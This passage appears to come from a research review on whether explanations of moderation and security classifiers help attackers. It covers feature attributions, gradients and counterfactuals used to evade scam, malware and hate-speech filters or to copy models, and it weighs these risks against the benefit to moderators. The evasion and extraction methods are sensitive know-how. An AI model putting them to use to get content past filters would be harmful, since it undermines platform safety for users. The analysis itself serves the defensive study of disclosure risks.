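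Lowd and Meek's attacker chooses his own queries. Otto and colleagues also consider someone who only has a collection of past decisions, like a spammer with an archive of blocked and delivered mail. He can still infer some of the filter's other decisions without querying it. If a linear filter delivers an email with two links and blocks an otherwise identical one with four, it must also block one with six. Otto and colleagues derive the full set of inputs whose decisions follow from the known ones, and checking whether a given input belongs to this set takes little computation.

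### When features interact

The scam filter from the previous section isn't linear. It gives a score of 0.90 to a message with a link, a new account and a payment word, whose Shapley values are 0.383, 0.183 and 0.233 respectively. The threshold is still 0.55. If the sender removes the payment word, the score drops to 0.50 and the filter lets the message through. Subtracting the word's Shapley value from 0.90 wrongly predicts a score of 0.667, which would still be blocked.

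| Feature removed | Score predicted by subtraction | Actual score | Prediction | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 0.517 | 0.30 | Allowed | Allowed |
| New account | 0.717 | 0.60 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Payment word | 0.667 | 0.50 | Blocked | Allowed |

The error comes from interactions, the effects that features have only in combination. The payment word adds 0.10 to an empty message and the link adds 0.20. Together they add 0.50, so the combination adds an extra 0.20. Having all three features adds another 0.10 beyond what the single features and the pairs explain. When the sender removes the payment word, the score falls by the word's own 0.10 plus both extras, a total of 0.40. The Shapley value divides each extra equally among the features that produce it, so it credits the payment word with its own 0.10, half of the 0.20 and a third of the 0.10, for a total of 0.233.

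Subtraction always underestimates the effect of an edit in this filter, but in others it overestimates the effect because features are redundant. For example, a filter might give 0.80 to any message containing "invoice", "payment" or both, and 0.10 to a message with neither. If a message has both words, each gets a Shapley value of 0.35. Subtracting one of these values predicts that removing the word will lower the score to 0.45, but the score stays at 0.80.

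Both the scammer and the plumber could make this mistake. The scammer needs his link because victims pay through it. He might conclude from the attributions that only removing the link would work, and give up when deleting one word would have been enough. But the attributions correctly rank the three features by how much removing each one lowers the score, and he can always test an edited message by sending it.

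A different filter could produce the same explanation for this message. If it starts at 0.10 and always adds 0.383 for a link, 0.183 for a new account and 0.233 for a payment word, the full message again scores 0.90, apart from rounding, and the Shapley values are the same. This filter does give 0.667 to the message without the payment word, and blocks it. The sender cannot tell from the explanation which of the two filters he is dealing with.

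### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this ambiguity is very general. They imagine someone who sees an attribution and has to choose between two descriptions of how the score behaves near the message. For example, the score might rise or fall as the number of links increases. The theorem has three conditions:

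- The attribution method is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet both requirements.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range that the person is asking about.
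- The classifier comes from a family flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the message with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually qualify.

Under these conditions, any behaviour near the message is compatible with any attribution. Suppose, for example, that a filter's score depends only on the number of links, and is 0.90 for a message with three links and 0.10 for the baseline with none. By completeness, the attribution must equal the difference, 0.80, whatever the score for two links. If that score is 0.60, the sender should remove a link, but if it is 0.95, removing one would make things worse.

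No rule based only on the attribution is therefore reliably better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues express this as specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity. If a rule recognises a rising score with a probability of at least 80% for every classifier whose score rises, then for some classifiers whose score falls it is right at most 20% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the attribution and guessing "rising" at random 80% of the time.

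Bilodeau and colleagues give two answers to the objection that this is a worst case and that real classifiers may be better behaved. They first prove that, in a very simple family of formulas with one feature and one randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the attribution is wrong for at least a quarter of the formulas under a suitable baseline.

They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They tested whether attribution methods could identify whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. To get the true answers, they moved the feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did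 well on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

These experiments are a reason to take the theorem seriously for ordinary networks, though none of them involved text. The theorem doesn't directly cover features with only two values, such as whether a word is present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to features with more than a few values. The two scam filters with the same explanation show that the problem can arise with two-valued features too, but not how often.

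The theorem also leaves out linear classifiers, whose attributions do reveal the weights. It concerns what someone can infer from attributions alone. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that anyone who can query the classifier often enough can directly observe how it behaves. In their example, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which a small change to any of ten features matters, with no false alarms, as long as the score can't change too abruptly.

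So the theorem doesn't make attributions safe to release. An evader can use one to decide what to try first, then adjust based on the filter's response. An honest sender faces the same uncertainty but is less likely to submit many versions of the same message.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for much simpler functions. It shows that attributions to single features can fail with just one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing the score to groups instead. Grouping reduces the error in the scam filter. If the operator treats the link and the payment word as one feature, the pair gets 0.60 and the new account gets 0.20. Subtracting the pair's attribution predicts a score of 0.30 without the pair, but the actual score is 0.20. The remaining error comes from the new account's interactions with the pair.

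### Direction, amount and location

A gradient gives the direction in which the score changes fastest. A Shapley value measures how much a feature contributes to the difference between the score and its baseline, but it doesn't show where between the baseline and the input the decision changes. A counterfactual is an input that receives the other decision, so it identifies a point on the other side of the boundary.

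The linear classifier shows the difference if its features can take any value. Its gradient is the same everywhere and equals its list of weights, (3, 1, 0.5). But many classifiers convert their scores into probabilities, usually with the logistic function. This turns a score of 2.5 into a probability of 0.924 and shrinks the gradient at that message to about (0.21, 0.07, 0.035). The gradient's direction is the same, since the numbers are still in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1, but the distance to the boundary is harder to judge. An attacker who assumed that the probability would keep falling at its current rate would expect to reach the boundary, at 0.5, after moving 1.9 units, but it is only 0.78 units away.

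The size of a gradient does contain a clue about location. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that gradient-based explanations tend to vary more across features when an input is close to the decision boundary. In the example, the variance at the boundary is about 13 times the variance at the blocked message. (Shokri and colleagues used this to guess whether a record had been in the training data, because training tends to push the boundary away from the examples it uses.)

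For the same message, the nearest point on the boundary by straight-line distance is about (0.27, 0.76, 0.88). Reaching it requires lowering the features by 0.73, 0.24 and 0.12, again in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1. The shortest path to a flat boundary is always perpendicular to it, so the counterfactual reveals the boundary's direction as well as a point on it. Otto and colleagues prove that one such counterfactual is enough to recover the boundary of any linear classifier, with any number of features.

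The result depends on how the service measures distance. If it adds up the changes to each feature, the nearest counterfactual changes only a, lowering it to 0.17. The attacker learns that no feature has a larger weight than a, but nothing about how b compares with c. Otto and colleagues show that the attacker then usually needs n + 1 counterfactuals, or four in this case.

| What each answer contains | Queries needed to recover the three-feature boundary |
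|---|---|
| Yes or no | About 30, to locate three boundary points to within a thousandth of the range searched |
| Score | 4 |
| Shapley values and score | 1 if the attacker knows the averages, otherwise 2 |
| Gradient and score | 1 |
| Nearest counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1 |
| Nearest counterfactual, sum of changes | Usually 4 |

An operator can also return a robust counterfactual, which is far enough beyond the boundary that small changes don't reverse the decision. This is better for the plumber, whose next invoice won't exactly match the suggested one. Otto and colleagues find that it also makes the attack slightly harder. The attacker needs one extra yes-or-no answer if distance is measured in a straight line, and twice as many queries if it is measured as the sum of changes. Both results assume that he knows the safety margin.

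These results apply to exact counterfactuals and features that can take any value. A counterfactual for text usually changes as few words as possible, which is more like minimizing the sum of the changes, so it probably reveals less about the rest of the boundary. It can still be very useful for evasion. For the scam message, a counterfactual might be the same message without the payment word. The filter allows that version, although the attributions predicted that it would be blocked. If the scam still works without that word, the evader doesn't need to know the rest of the boundary.

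### Recovering neural networks from gradients

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies what gradients reveal about nonlinear networks, with a theory that covers networks with one layer of h hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the d input numbers and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The score is therefore linear within each region of the input space where the same units are active, and the gradient is constant there. At the border between two regions, a unit switches on or off, and the gradient changes by exactly that unit's contribution. These changes therefore reveal the units' weights.

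Milli and colleagues prove that an attacker can recover an equivalent of a network with d inputs and h hidden units from on the order of h log h gradient queries. An attacker who sees only the network's output needs on the order of d × h queries, because each output contains less information than a gradient. For example, a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 parameters. Each gradient contains 784 numbers rather than one, so about 100 gradients contain as many numbers as the network has parameters. The proof requires the hidden units' weights to be linearly independent, meaning that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others'.

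Oksuz and colleagues describe the d × h figure as a requirement for label queries, but in Milli and colleagues' set-up the queries return numerical outputs. An attacker who gets only a yes or no learns less from each query, so the advantage of gradients over a bare notice should be larger than this comparison suggests.

Milli and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers to match both the outputs and the gradients of the originals. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries for outputs alone. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold, and they helped very little when the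 attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

Later research confirmed that gradients save queries, but also showed that an attacker without suitable data may still need millions. Oksuz and colleagues describe MEGEX, a 2024 attack by Miura and colleagues that generates its own inputs. It needed 2.5 million queries to build an 81%-accurate copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 20 million for a similar attack without gradients. An operator would have a good chance of noticing either attack.

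The two studies also differ on whether processing the gradients protects the classifier. Milli and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of an input, and found it practically as useful to the attacker as the raw gradient. In the MEGEX experiments, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped the attacker on two datasets but were less effective on CIFAR-10. Averaging is therefore not a dependable defence, though it can remove some of the information an attacker needs.

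All of these experiments used images, where an attacker can change each pixel slightly. With text, the attacker has to replace whole words, and following a gradient may not lead to any real word. Oksuz and colleagues note that research on explanation-based attacks has concentrated on tabular data and images and barely covered text.

### Copying classifiers from counterfactuals

Counterfactuals are well suited to training a copy of a classifier because they lie close to the decision boundary, where the copy is most likely to be wrong. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained copies on ordinary queries and the counterfactuals the service returned. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income from census records, Oksuz and colleagues report that the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. The attacker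 knew each feature's distribution but not how the features were related.

Even without that knowledge, the attack could beat an older one that used eight times as many labels and knew the full distribution of the data. It worked better still if the service offered several different counterfactuals for each decision. Users may well want several, because some suggestions will be impractical for them, but each reply then reveals more of the boundary to an attacker.

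Agreement of 93% is an average over ordinary inputs, so a surrogate could reach it and still be wrong about the messages an evader is about to edit. In 2022, Wang and colleagues improved the surrogates by also asking for the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gave them points on both sides of the boundary. The improved surrogates were still approximate, with no guarantee of accuracy in any particular region.

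*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to recover decision trees exactly from counterfactuals. Each test in a tree compares a feature with a fixed value, and the nearest counterfactual reveals one of these values. The attack splits the input space at that value and searches each part separately, until no part contains a counterfactual. The resulting copy makes the same decision as the original for every possible input. The method also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, because a single large tree can represent the whole forest.

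In experiments on decision trees, Khouna and colleagues' attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an exact attack from 2016. PathFinding doesn't use counterfactuals, but it requires the service to identify which leaf of the tree each input reached. The new attack also produced better copies than the two surrogate methods at every number of queries tested. Surprisingly, the surrogate methods did better with approximate counterfactuals than with the nearest ones. Khouna and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of approximate counterfactuals, which don't all lie right next to the boundary.

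The worst case requires many more queries, because the number can grow with the product of the number of splitting values for each feature. Ten features with five values each could require almost 10 million queries. Khouna and colleagues prove that no method that repeatedly divides the input space in this way can guarantee a better result relative to an attacker who already knows the tree.

Their datasets had between 5 and 43 features after processing, and they tested forests on only the smallest of them. A filter that uses thousands of words would have far more features. The attack also depends on a service that always finds the nearest counterfactual and lets the attacker choose the region to search. A moderation notice that suggests one acceptable version of a blocked message does neither.

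## How much do explanations help attackers in experiments?

An attack that works with an explanation might have worked without one, so an operator deciding whether to release an explanation needs to know its marginal leakage, the difference it makes to the same attacker's success. Experiments have found effects ranging from an eightfold reduction in the queries an attacker needs to no benefit. The results depend on the kind of explanation and the attacker's goal and prior capability. Very few of the experiments involved text.

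### Isolating the explanation

Suppose an old attack gets 30% of scam messages past a filter. A new attack, which reads the filter's attributions and also searches more cleverly for edits, gets 70% through. If the new search gets 60% through without the attributions, the marginal leakage is only 10 of the extra 40 points, and the better search accounts for the other 30.

In many of the studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, the new attack used a different search method, more data or a different type of surrogate, as well as the explanations. Liu and colleagues, for example, tried to tell whether an image had been in a classifier's training data. Their attack altered the regions that an explanation marked as important and measured the fall in the classifier's confidence. It did much better than older attacks, but so did a version that divided up and altered the image without any explanation.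 The explanation therefore accounts for only part of the improvement.

In a cleaner test, Yan and colleagues copied image classifiers with one design, once from predictions alone and once from predictions plus explanations. Explanations raised the copies' accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and up to 9.25 points on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

Marginal leakage can also mean the number of queries an attacker saves while reaching the same level of success. That number depends on what counts as a query. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME scored 5,000 altered copies of the input to produce one explanation. An attacker who computes that explanation himself sends all 5,000 copies to the service, but if the service computes it, he sends one request and receives a summary of the 5,000 scores. Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting both the number of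 requests an attacker sends and the number of evaluations the service runs to answer them.

### Evasion experiments

The most informative evasion study is about malware. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) attacked seven malware classifiers and one handwritten-digit classifier, each with and without guidance from explanations. Five of the malware classifiers classified Windows programs by their behaviour when run, such as which system functions they called. The other two used the contents of the file.

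The unguided attack altered a sample's features step by step until the verdict changed. For the guided attack, the researchers first ran LIME on the malware samples and SHAP on the digits, then altered only the features that counted towards the correct verdict. The table shows each classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | Before the attack | Unguided attack | Guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
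| Behaviour: neural network | 96.0 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Behaviour: logistic regression | 95.0 | 21.8 | 0 |
| Behaviour: random forest | 96.0 | 18.6 | 0 |
| Behaviour: decision tree | 96.0 | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| Behaviour: extra trees | 96.0 | 16.3 | 0 |
| File contents: boosted trees | 97.3 | 56.1 | 27.2 |
| File contents: neural network | 93.0 | 12.1 | 11.7 |
| Digits: neural network | 99.4 | 33.1 | 24.7 |
| **Average** | **96.1** | **21.5** | **8.1** |

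The researchers found that guidance from explanations lowered accuracy by a further 13.4 percentage points on average. The unguided attack had already lowered it by about 75 points, so most of the damage didn't require explanations. The further drop would still matter to an operator, because a classifier that was right about one altered sample in five would, with guidance, be right about only one in twelve. Guidance lowered accuracy by a further 29 points for the boosted trees, but by only 0.4 for the neural network that used the same kind of features.

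The guidance helped even though it was often wrong. According to LIME and SHAP, 36% of the unguided attack's changes pushed the classifier towards the correct verdict, which is the opposite of what an evader wants. Guidance reduced this to about 16% on average. For the random forest it was still 51%, yet the classifier failed on every altered sample. (These percentages come from the same explanation methods that guided the attack, so they may share its errors.)

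The comparison is fairer than most because the basic attack stays the same. However, the researchers computed the explanations themselves from the classifiers' predictions, using data set aside for the purpose, rather than getting them from a service. They don't say how many queries this took. The 13.4 points therefore measure the benefit of having attributions, which an attacker might have been able to get without the operator's help.

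Amich and Eshete also changed only the lists of features that the classifiers read. They explicitly left aside the problem of building working programs with those features. A real evader needs a program that still works, just as the scammer needs to keep the payment link that his victims have to click.

Images are easier to alter than programs or messages, because a picture usually looks the same after a few pixels change. *XSUB* (Vu, Lai and Nguyen, 2024) used SHAP to find the most influential pixels in an image and replaced them with influential pixels from an image of another class. On CIFAR-10, replacing a single pixel made the classifier mislabel up to 79.6% of the images it had previously labelled correctly. The attack needs a small, fixed number of queries per image.

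This success rate is high, but it doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. Vu and colleagues compare their attack with EG-Booster, a later attack by Amich and Eshete that succeeded on 28.9% of images. EG-Booster also uses explanations, so the comparison doesn't include an attack that works without them.

Increasing the size of the change also raised the success rate, from 10.3% with a multiplier of 1 to 79.6% with a multiplier of 100, when one pixel was replaced. At 100, the new pixel value would usually fall outside the range an image file can store, unless it was clipped afterwards. A fair control would apply an equally large change to a randomly chosen pixel.

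The experiment closest to content moderation is in *Exploiting Explainability to Design Adversarial Attacks and Evaluate Attack Resilience* (Kumbam, Syed and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained three types of neural network to detect hate speech, used LIME to find the words that mattered most, and used an automated tool to replace such words with synonyms. They also calculated a "degree of explainability" for each network, based on how many words in a sentence had unusually high LIME weights. Under attack, the network with the highest degree of explainability lost the largest share of its accuracy, and the network with the lowest degree lost the smallest.

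Kumbam and colleagues conclude that making a model more explainable may make it easier to attack. Their experiment can't establish this, because it compares only three networks, which also differ in design and training. The researchers suggest that the most robust one, a compact version of the language model BERT, may have benefited from its extensive earlier training and better handling of context.

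More importantly for an operator, the attacker always had the explanations. The experiment compares different classifiers, so it doesn't show whether the same classifier would be safer if its operator kept the explanations secret. The tool could handle only texts under 100 characters. The researchers also don't report asking people whether the altered texts were still hateful, and the classifier is right to let a text through if a synonym has removed the hatred.

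In *On the Amplification of Security and Privacy Risks by Post-hoc Explanations*, Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) found that feature-importance explanations can reduce the number of queries needed for evasion, extraction and membership inference, according to the summary in *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Attackers without explanations might still eventually succeed just as often.

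### Extraction experiments

Researchers have isolated the effect of explanations more often in model extraction. The clearest large benefit comes from raw gradients. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) studies an attacker who has no images of his own and trains a second network to generate them. To improve the generator, he needs to know how the target's scores respond to changes in an image. Without explanations, he has to estimate this from the score of a slightly altered image, whereas a service that explains its outputs with gradients gives him the exact gradient.

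Both versions of the attack used the same network designs and training settings. After 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, the copy made with gradients was 92.3% accurate, compared with 80.6% for the copy made without them. The eightfold reduction in queries mentioned earlier, from 20 million to 2.5 million, comes from the later version of the experiment that Oksuz and colleagues describe.

Most of the reduction in queries must come from the quality of the gradients. By Miura and colleagues' calculation, skipping the extra query for each estimate reduces the number of queries by only one in seven, while the actual reduction was seven in eight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and one altered copy gives a very rough idea of how the scores depend on all of them. An ordinary reply contains ten scores, while a reply with gradients contains 30,720 numbers, one for each combination of an input number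 and one of the ten classes.

Some runs failed, and the researchers restarted any whose copy was still below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries. A real attacker would have to make the queries in the failed runs too.

Operators are more likely to release attributions than gradients, and the evidence on attributions is less alarming. AUTOLYCUS, a 2024 attack, uses attributions from LIME or SHAP to choose its queries. It finds the features that mattered most for one input, changes them to create new inputs, queries the classifier with them, and trains a surrogate on the answers. On a breast cancer dataset, it closely copied a logistic regression model with 100 queries. It didn't work on images because explanations of single pixels were too uninformative, and it needed more varied data to copy complex decision trees.

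It's unclear from these results whether the explanations were responsible, so Magara and colleagues tested the explanations' effect separately. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of six tabular datasets, for 30 combinations. The datasets included census records, mushrooms and handwritten digits, with each digit reduced to 16 numbers. They then replaced the features the explanation ranked highest with randomly chosen ones and left the rest of the attack unchanged.

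On average, the ranking made no clear difference. With SHAP, the surrogate's agreement with the original was 0.16 percentage points lower when the attack used the ranking, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to +1.35. With LIME, it was 0.64 points lower, with an interval from −2.53 to +1.18. Some individual effects were large, in both directions. On the mushroom data, SHAP's ranking raised agreement by 9.8 points against a decision tree and lowered it by 11.2 points against a logistic regression. The researchers found no rule that predicted which classifiers would be easier to copy with a ranking.

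LIME also gave the attacker values to try next. It divides each numeric feature into ranges before explaining a decision, so an explanation might read "account age between 12 and 90 days: +0.15". AUTOLYCUS tries the limits of these ranges, called bin edges. Using them instead of fixed steps from the current value improved agreement by 6.7 points on average and by 41 points at most.

But LIME's default bin edges are the quartiles of the background data. If a quarter of the accounts in that data are less than 12 days old, one edge is at 12 days, regardless of how the classifier uses account age. An attacker with similar data can calculate nearly the same edges. Magara and colleagues tested this on the 12 combinations where the edges had clearly helped. The attacker's own edges worked about as well as the service's, and on the dataset with the largest gains, one example per class was usually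 enough to calculate them.

The service's edges helped the attacker more when his data was unrepresentative. When he had examples of only 6 of the 17 classes in one dataset or 4 of the 10 in another, the service's edges beat his own by 5.4 points on average. His own edges still added about 20 points compared with using none.

Magara and colleagues then compared five complete attacks. The last one uses no explanations from the service but adds more varied queries and a search for inputs near the decision boundary. All five had the same query limit, which was 1,000 for most datasets.

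| How the attacker chooses features | Where he gets values to try | Average agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Fixed steps | 68.8% |
| Service's ranking | Fixed steps | 69.6% |
| Service's ranking | Service's bin edges | 76.3% |
| At random | His own bin edges | 76.8% |
| At random | His own bin edges, plus the wider search | 80.1% |

Marginal leakage in the table depends on the baseline attack. The full LIME explanation seems to leak 7.5 points if the attacker would otherwise use fixed steps, but nothing if he would otherwise calculate his own bin edges. An operator who wants to know how much a release helps attackers should compare attacks that use it with the best attack available without it.

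A measure that stops one attack may give a false sense of security. Withholding the bin edges reduced AUTOLYCUS's agreement with one logistic regression classifier from 80.4% to 39.5%, but an attack that used no explanations reached 91.6% agreement with the same classifier.

These results apply to an attacker who sees the probability of each class, knows what type of model he is copying and has some data of the right kind. The final attack did worse than AUTOLYCUS on the two datasets with only categorical features. It could also fall behind when the attacker had only 100 queries, because it used many of them on its wider search. The test covers only the use of a ranking to choose features, so it doesn't show whether the sizes of the attributions would help in some other way.

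### Why the results differ

The findings on gradients and rankings don't conflict, because a gradient contains much more information than a ranking. A gradient covers every input number, while a ranking identifies three features for AUTOLYCUS to change but not the values to give them.

The attackers also had different goals. An evader needs to change only one piece of content, and the obvious features to change are the ones that matter for that piece. Someone copying a classifier needs to know how it behaves on many kinds of input, and may learn less by repeatedly changing features he knows are important than he would from a random selection. This could explain why attributions helped attackers evade malware classifiers but didn't help them copy tabular ones, although no experiment has tested both goals on the same classifier.

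The number of features probably matters too. One of the tabular datasets had only seven, so an attacker who picks three at random has a 43% chance of including the most important one. The behavioural malware classifiers used 1,549 features, which reduces the chance to about 0.2%. For a 50-word message, it is 6%. By this reasoning, a ranking should help an attacker more against a text classifier than Magara and colleagues' results suggest. They also warn against applying their results to inputs with many features.

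Finally, the unguided attackers differed in skill. The malware attack without explanations was fairly simple, so guidance had plenty of room to improve it. An unguided attacker who measured the effect of each change might have closed some of the gap, but would have been producing their own explanation.

### Explanations that attackers compute themselves

LIME and KernelSHAP need only a classifier's scores, so an attacker who can see the scores can generate explanations without the operator's help. Oksuz and colleagues treat these attacker-derived explanations as a separate source of the same information, which remains available after the operator turns off its own explanations.

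Several studies in their review used this approach. One extraction attack on image classifiers kept part of its advantage when the attacker had to produce the explanations himself. In another study, the attacker saw only the model's decisions, not its scores, but used at most 500 queries to work out which features mattered and then identified some of the records in the training data. Researchers have also defeated a deployed AI safeguard using only its yes-or-no answers.

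Withholding an attribution makes an attacker use more queries, but usually doesn't stop him. How many more depends on how good an explanation he needs. To measure the effect of removing each word from a 50-word message, he needs 51 scores, including one for the original. To match LIME's accuracy in the example from Ribeiro and colleagues, he would need 5,000. Estimating a gradient on CIFAR-10 by changing each input number separately would take 3,073 queries. But in Miura and colleagues' experiment, the attack without explanations used only one extra query per estimate, so access to gradients reduced the number of queries by a factor of eight rather than several thousand.

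A released attribution sometimes reveals something that an evader would miss by removing one word at a time. For example, the filter described earlier gives 0.80 to any message containing "invoice", "payment" or both. If a message contains both, removing either one doesn't change the score, but the Shapley values show that both count. The evader could also discover this by testing the message with both words removed. That takes one more query if the message has only two words, but a 50-word message has 1,225 pairs to test.

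An explanation that an attacker works out himself may also differ from the operator's. He has to choose his own baseline, and he can test only the features he controls. For example, he can rewrite his message as often as he likes, but he can't easily measure how much his account's age counts without opening other accounts or waiting. An operator that releases attributions for such features may reveal something he would have had trouble finding out.

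### When the saving matters

How much it helps an attacker to avoid 50 or 5,000 queries depends on how long each query takes and what limits the service sets. With a program that gets one score a second, 51 queries take less than a minute. If the service returns only decisions and closes an account after ten blocked messages, the attacker could need several accounts. If he has to ask a support desk that takes two days to reply, and must wait for each answer before asking again, 51 answers take more than three months. In that case, a single detailed explanation could determine whether he evades the filter or gives up, especially if the filter has changed by then.

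| What the attacker faces | What a released attribution saves him |
|---|---|
| Free scores, instant replies, no account checks | Very little |
| Free scores, but a small daily limit | Days or weeks |
| Decisions only, instant replies | More, because each answer tells him less |
| Decisions only, slow replies, and bans for repeated violations | Possibly the whole attack |

This ordering is inferred from how many queries an attacker needs, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It implies that an attribution helps an attacker most where senders otherwise get only a notice, which is also where honest senders have the least information for correcting a mistake. The attribution adds less where the service already reveals a lot, as OpenAI's moderation service does by returning a score for each category.

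A large scam operation can use the results of its queries for a million messages, so an explanation may save it only a trivial number of queries per message. Someone with a single account and one post to publish has less to gain from thousands of tests and may not know how to run them. A readable explanation could help this person more than it helps the scam operation, because it replaces skill as well as queries. The experiments don't cover this kind of evader, since their attackers all compute or process explanations with software.

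Query limits don't always preserve the operator's advantage either. Oksuz and colleagues note that an attacker can split his queries among several identities, and that he has fewer queries to hide when the replies are more informative.

### The gap in the evidence on text

The review by Oksuz and colleagues is the broadest comparison of explanation-based attacks up to August 2026, but it excludes evasion, and they found little work on text or language models. Of its 25 studies, 13 concern extraction, nine membership inference and four the reconstruction of private data, with one study counted twice.

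These experiments provide very little direct evidence about what a moderation service should disclose. Amich and Eshete compare attacks with and without explanations, but on malware and digit classifiers. Kumbam and colleagues attack hate speech classifiers but don't include an attacker without explanations for comparison. Neither study tests reason codes or written rationales, which are much more common than SHAP values in notices to users.

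Oksuz and colleagues propose a benchmark that would offer the same classifier through several interfaces: decisions only, scores, feature attributions and counterfactuals. The attacker's other knowledge would stay the same throughout. Such a benchmark could measure evasion as well as privacy attacks, but for text, people would also have to read the messages that got through and judge whether they were still prohibited.

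## Do explanations help moderators and users, and are they true?

An explanation is worth some risk of evasion only if it helps the people who read it. In experiments, explanations have made moderators a little faster but rarely more accurate. Users who receive an explanation are more likely to see a removal as fair. But an explanation can help its reader without reflecting how the classifier made its decision. People, not classifiers, wrote the explanations that helped moderators most.

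### Moderators

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested whether highlighted words help people notice a classifier's mistakes. They showed 480 crowdworkers 48 comments each from Wikipedia discussion pages. Participants predicted what share of 54 earlier readers had called each comment toxic, choosing one of four ranges. Some saw only the comment. Others also saw the classifier's prediction, red highlighting on the words that led to it, or both.

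The researchers chose many comments that the classifier got wrong, because if it had usually been right, an explanation could have raised people's accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the classifier.

| What participants saw with the comment | Correct | Too low | Too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
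| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than five percentage points. The classifier was right only 37.5% of the time. Seeing its prediction shifted people's answers towards that prediction, whether it was right or wrong, and highlights did not correct this.

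The highlights did save time. Participants took 1.7 seconds longer per comment when they saw a prediction, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion, and adding highlights removed that delay.

When people saw highlights without a prediction, they also overestimated the toxicity of fewer comments and underestimated it in more. Carton and colleagues suspect that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked the rest. If the classifier found nothing toxic, it highlighted little or nothing, and participants were less inclined to question missing highlights than visible ones. This shift might suit an operator worried about wrongful removals, but probably not one screening for threats.

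Highlights can't show what a post implies but doesn't state. In *BiasX* (2023), 454 crowdworkers judged 30 posts, some with a short written explanation. The explanation named the targeted group and the implied stereotype if the post was toxic, or gave the reason it was harmless, such as that it swore without expressing prejudice. Twenty of the posts were hard cases that a toxicity classifier had misclassified, half of them toxic and half harmless.

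Explanations written by the researchers raised participants' accuracy by 7.2 points on the hard toxic posts, 7.7 points on the hard harmless ones and 4.7 points overall. Explanations written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, raised accuracy on the hard toxic posts by only 2.4 points. Four in ten of its explanations for those posts were wrong, and a wrong explanation could lower accuracy. When GPT-3.5 described one subtly toxic post as harmless, 39.8% of the participants who saw that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation.

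The researchers wrote their explanations after agreeing on the right answers, so part of the gain may come simply from telling people the answer. Even then, participants got only 64.1% of their judgements right on the hard toxic posts, so they often rejected a correct explanation. The explanations also added four to five seconds per post. The researchers consider this delay reasonable in exchange for more careful decisions, but it would add up to a lot of time on a platform with millions of posts to review.

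In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested 25 professional moderators at Snapchat rather than crowdworkers, who have little training and no policy to memorise. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tagged phrases. In a post calling immigrants parasites, for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

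Showing the rule had no detectable effect on the average time, which changed by 0.02 seconds. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, with no significant change in accuracy. A moderator who reviews 1,000 posts a day would save about 22 minutes. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tags, while 92% said they ignored the rule or looked at it only when in doubt.

The effect varied a lot between moderators. With tags, 36% became significantly faster, 52% didn't change and 12% became slower. Those who slowed down had all seen the tags in their first round, when they were probably still getting used to unfamiliar posts.

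Human annotators produced the tags, and the researchers made about 80% of the explanations correct. The best published model for producing such tags scored about 53 out of 100, so a platform that generated them automatically might not save any time.

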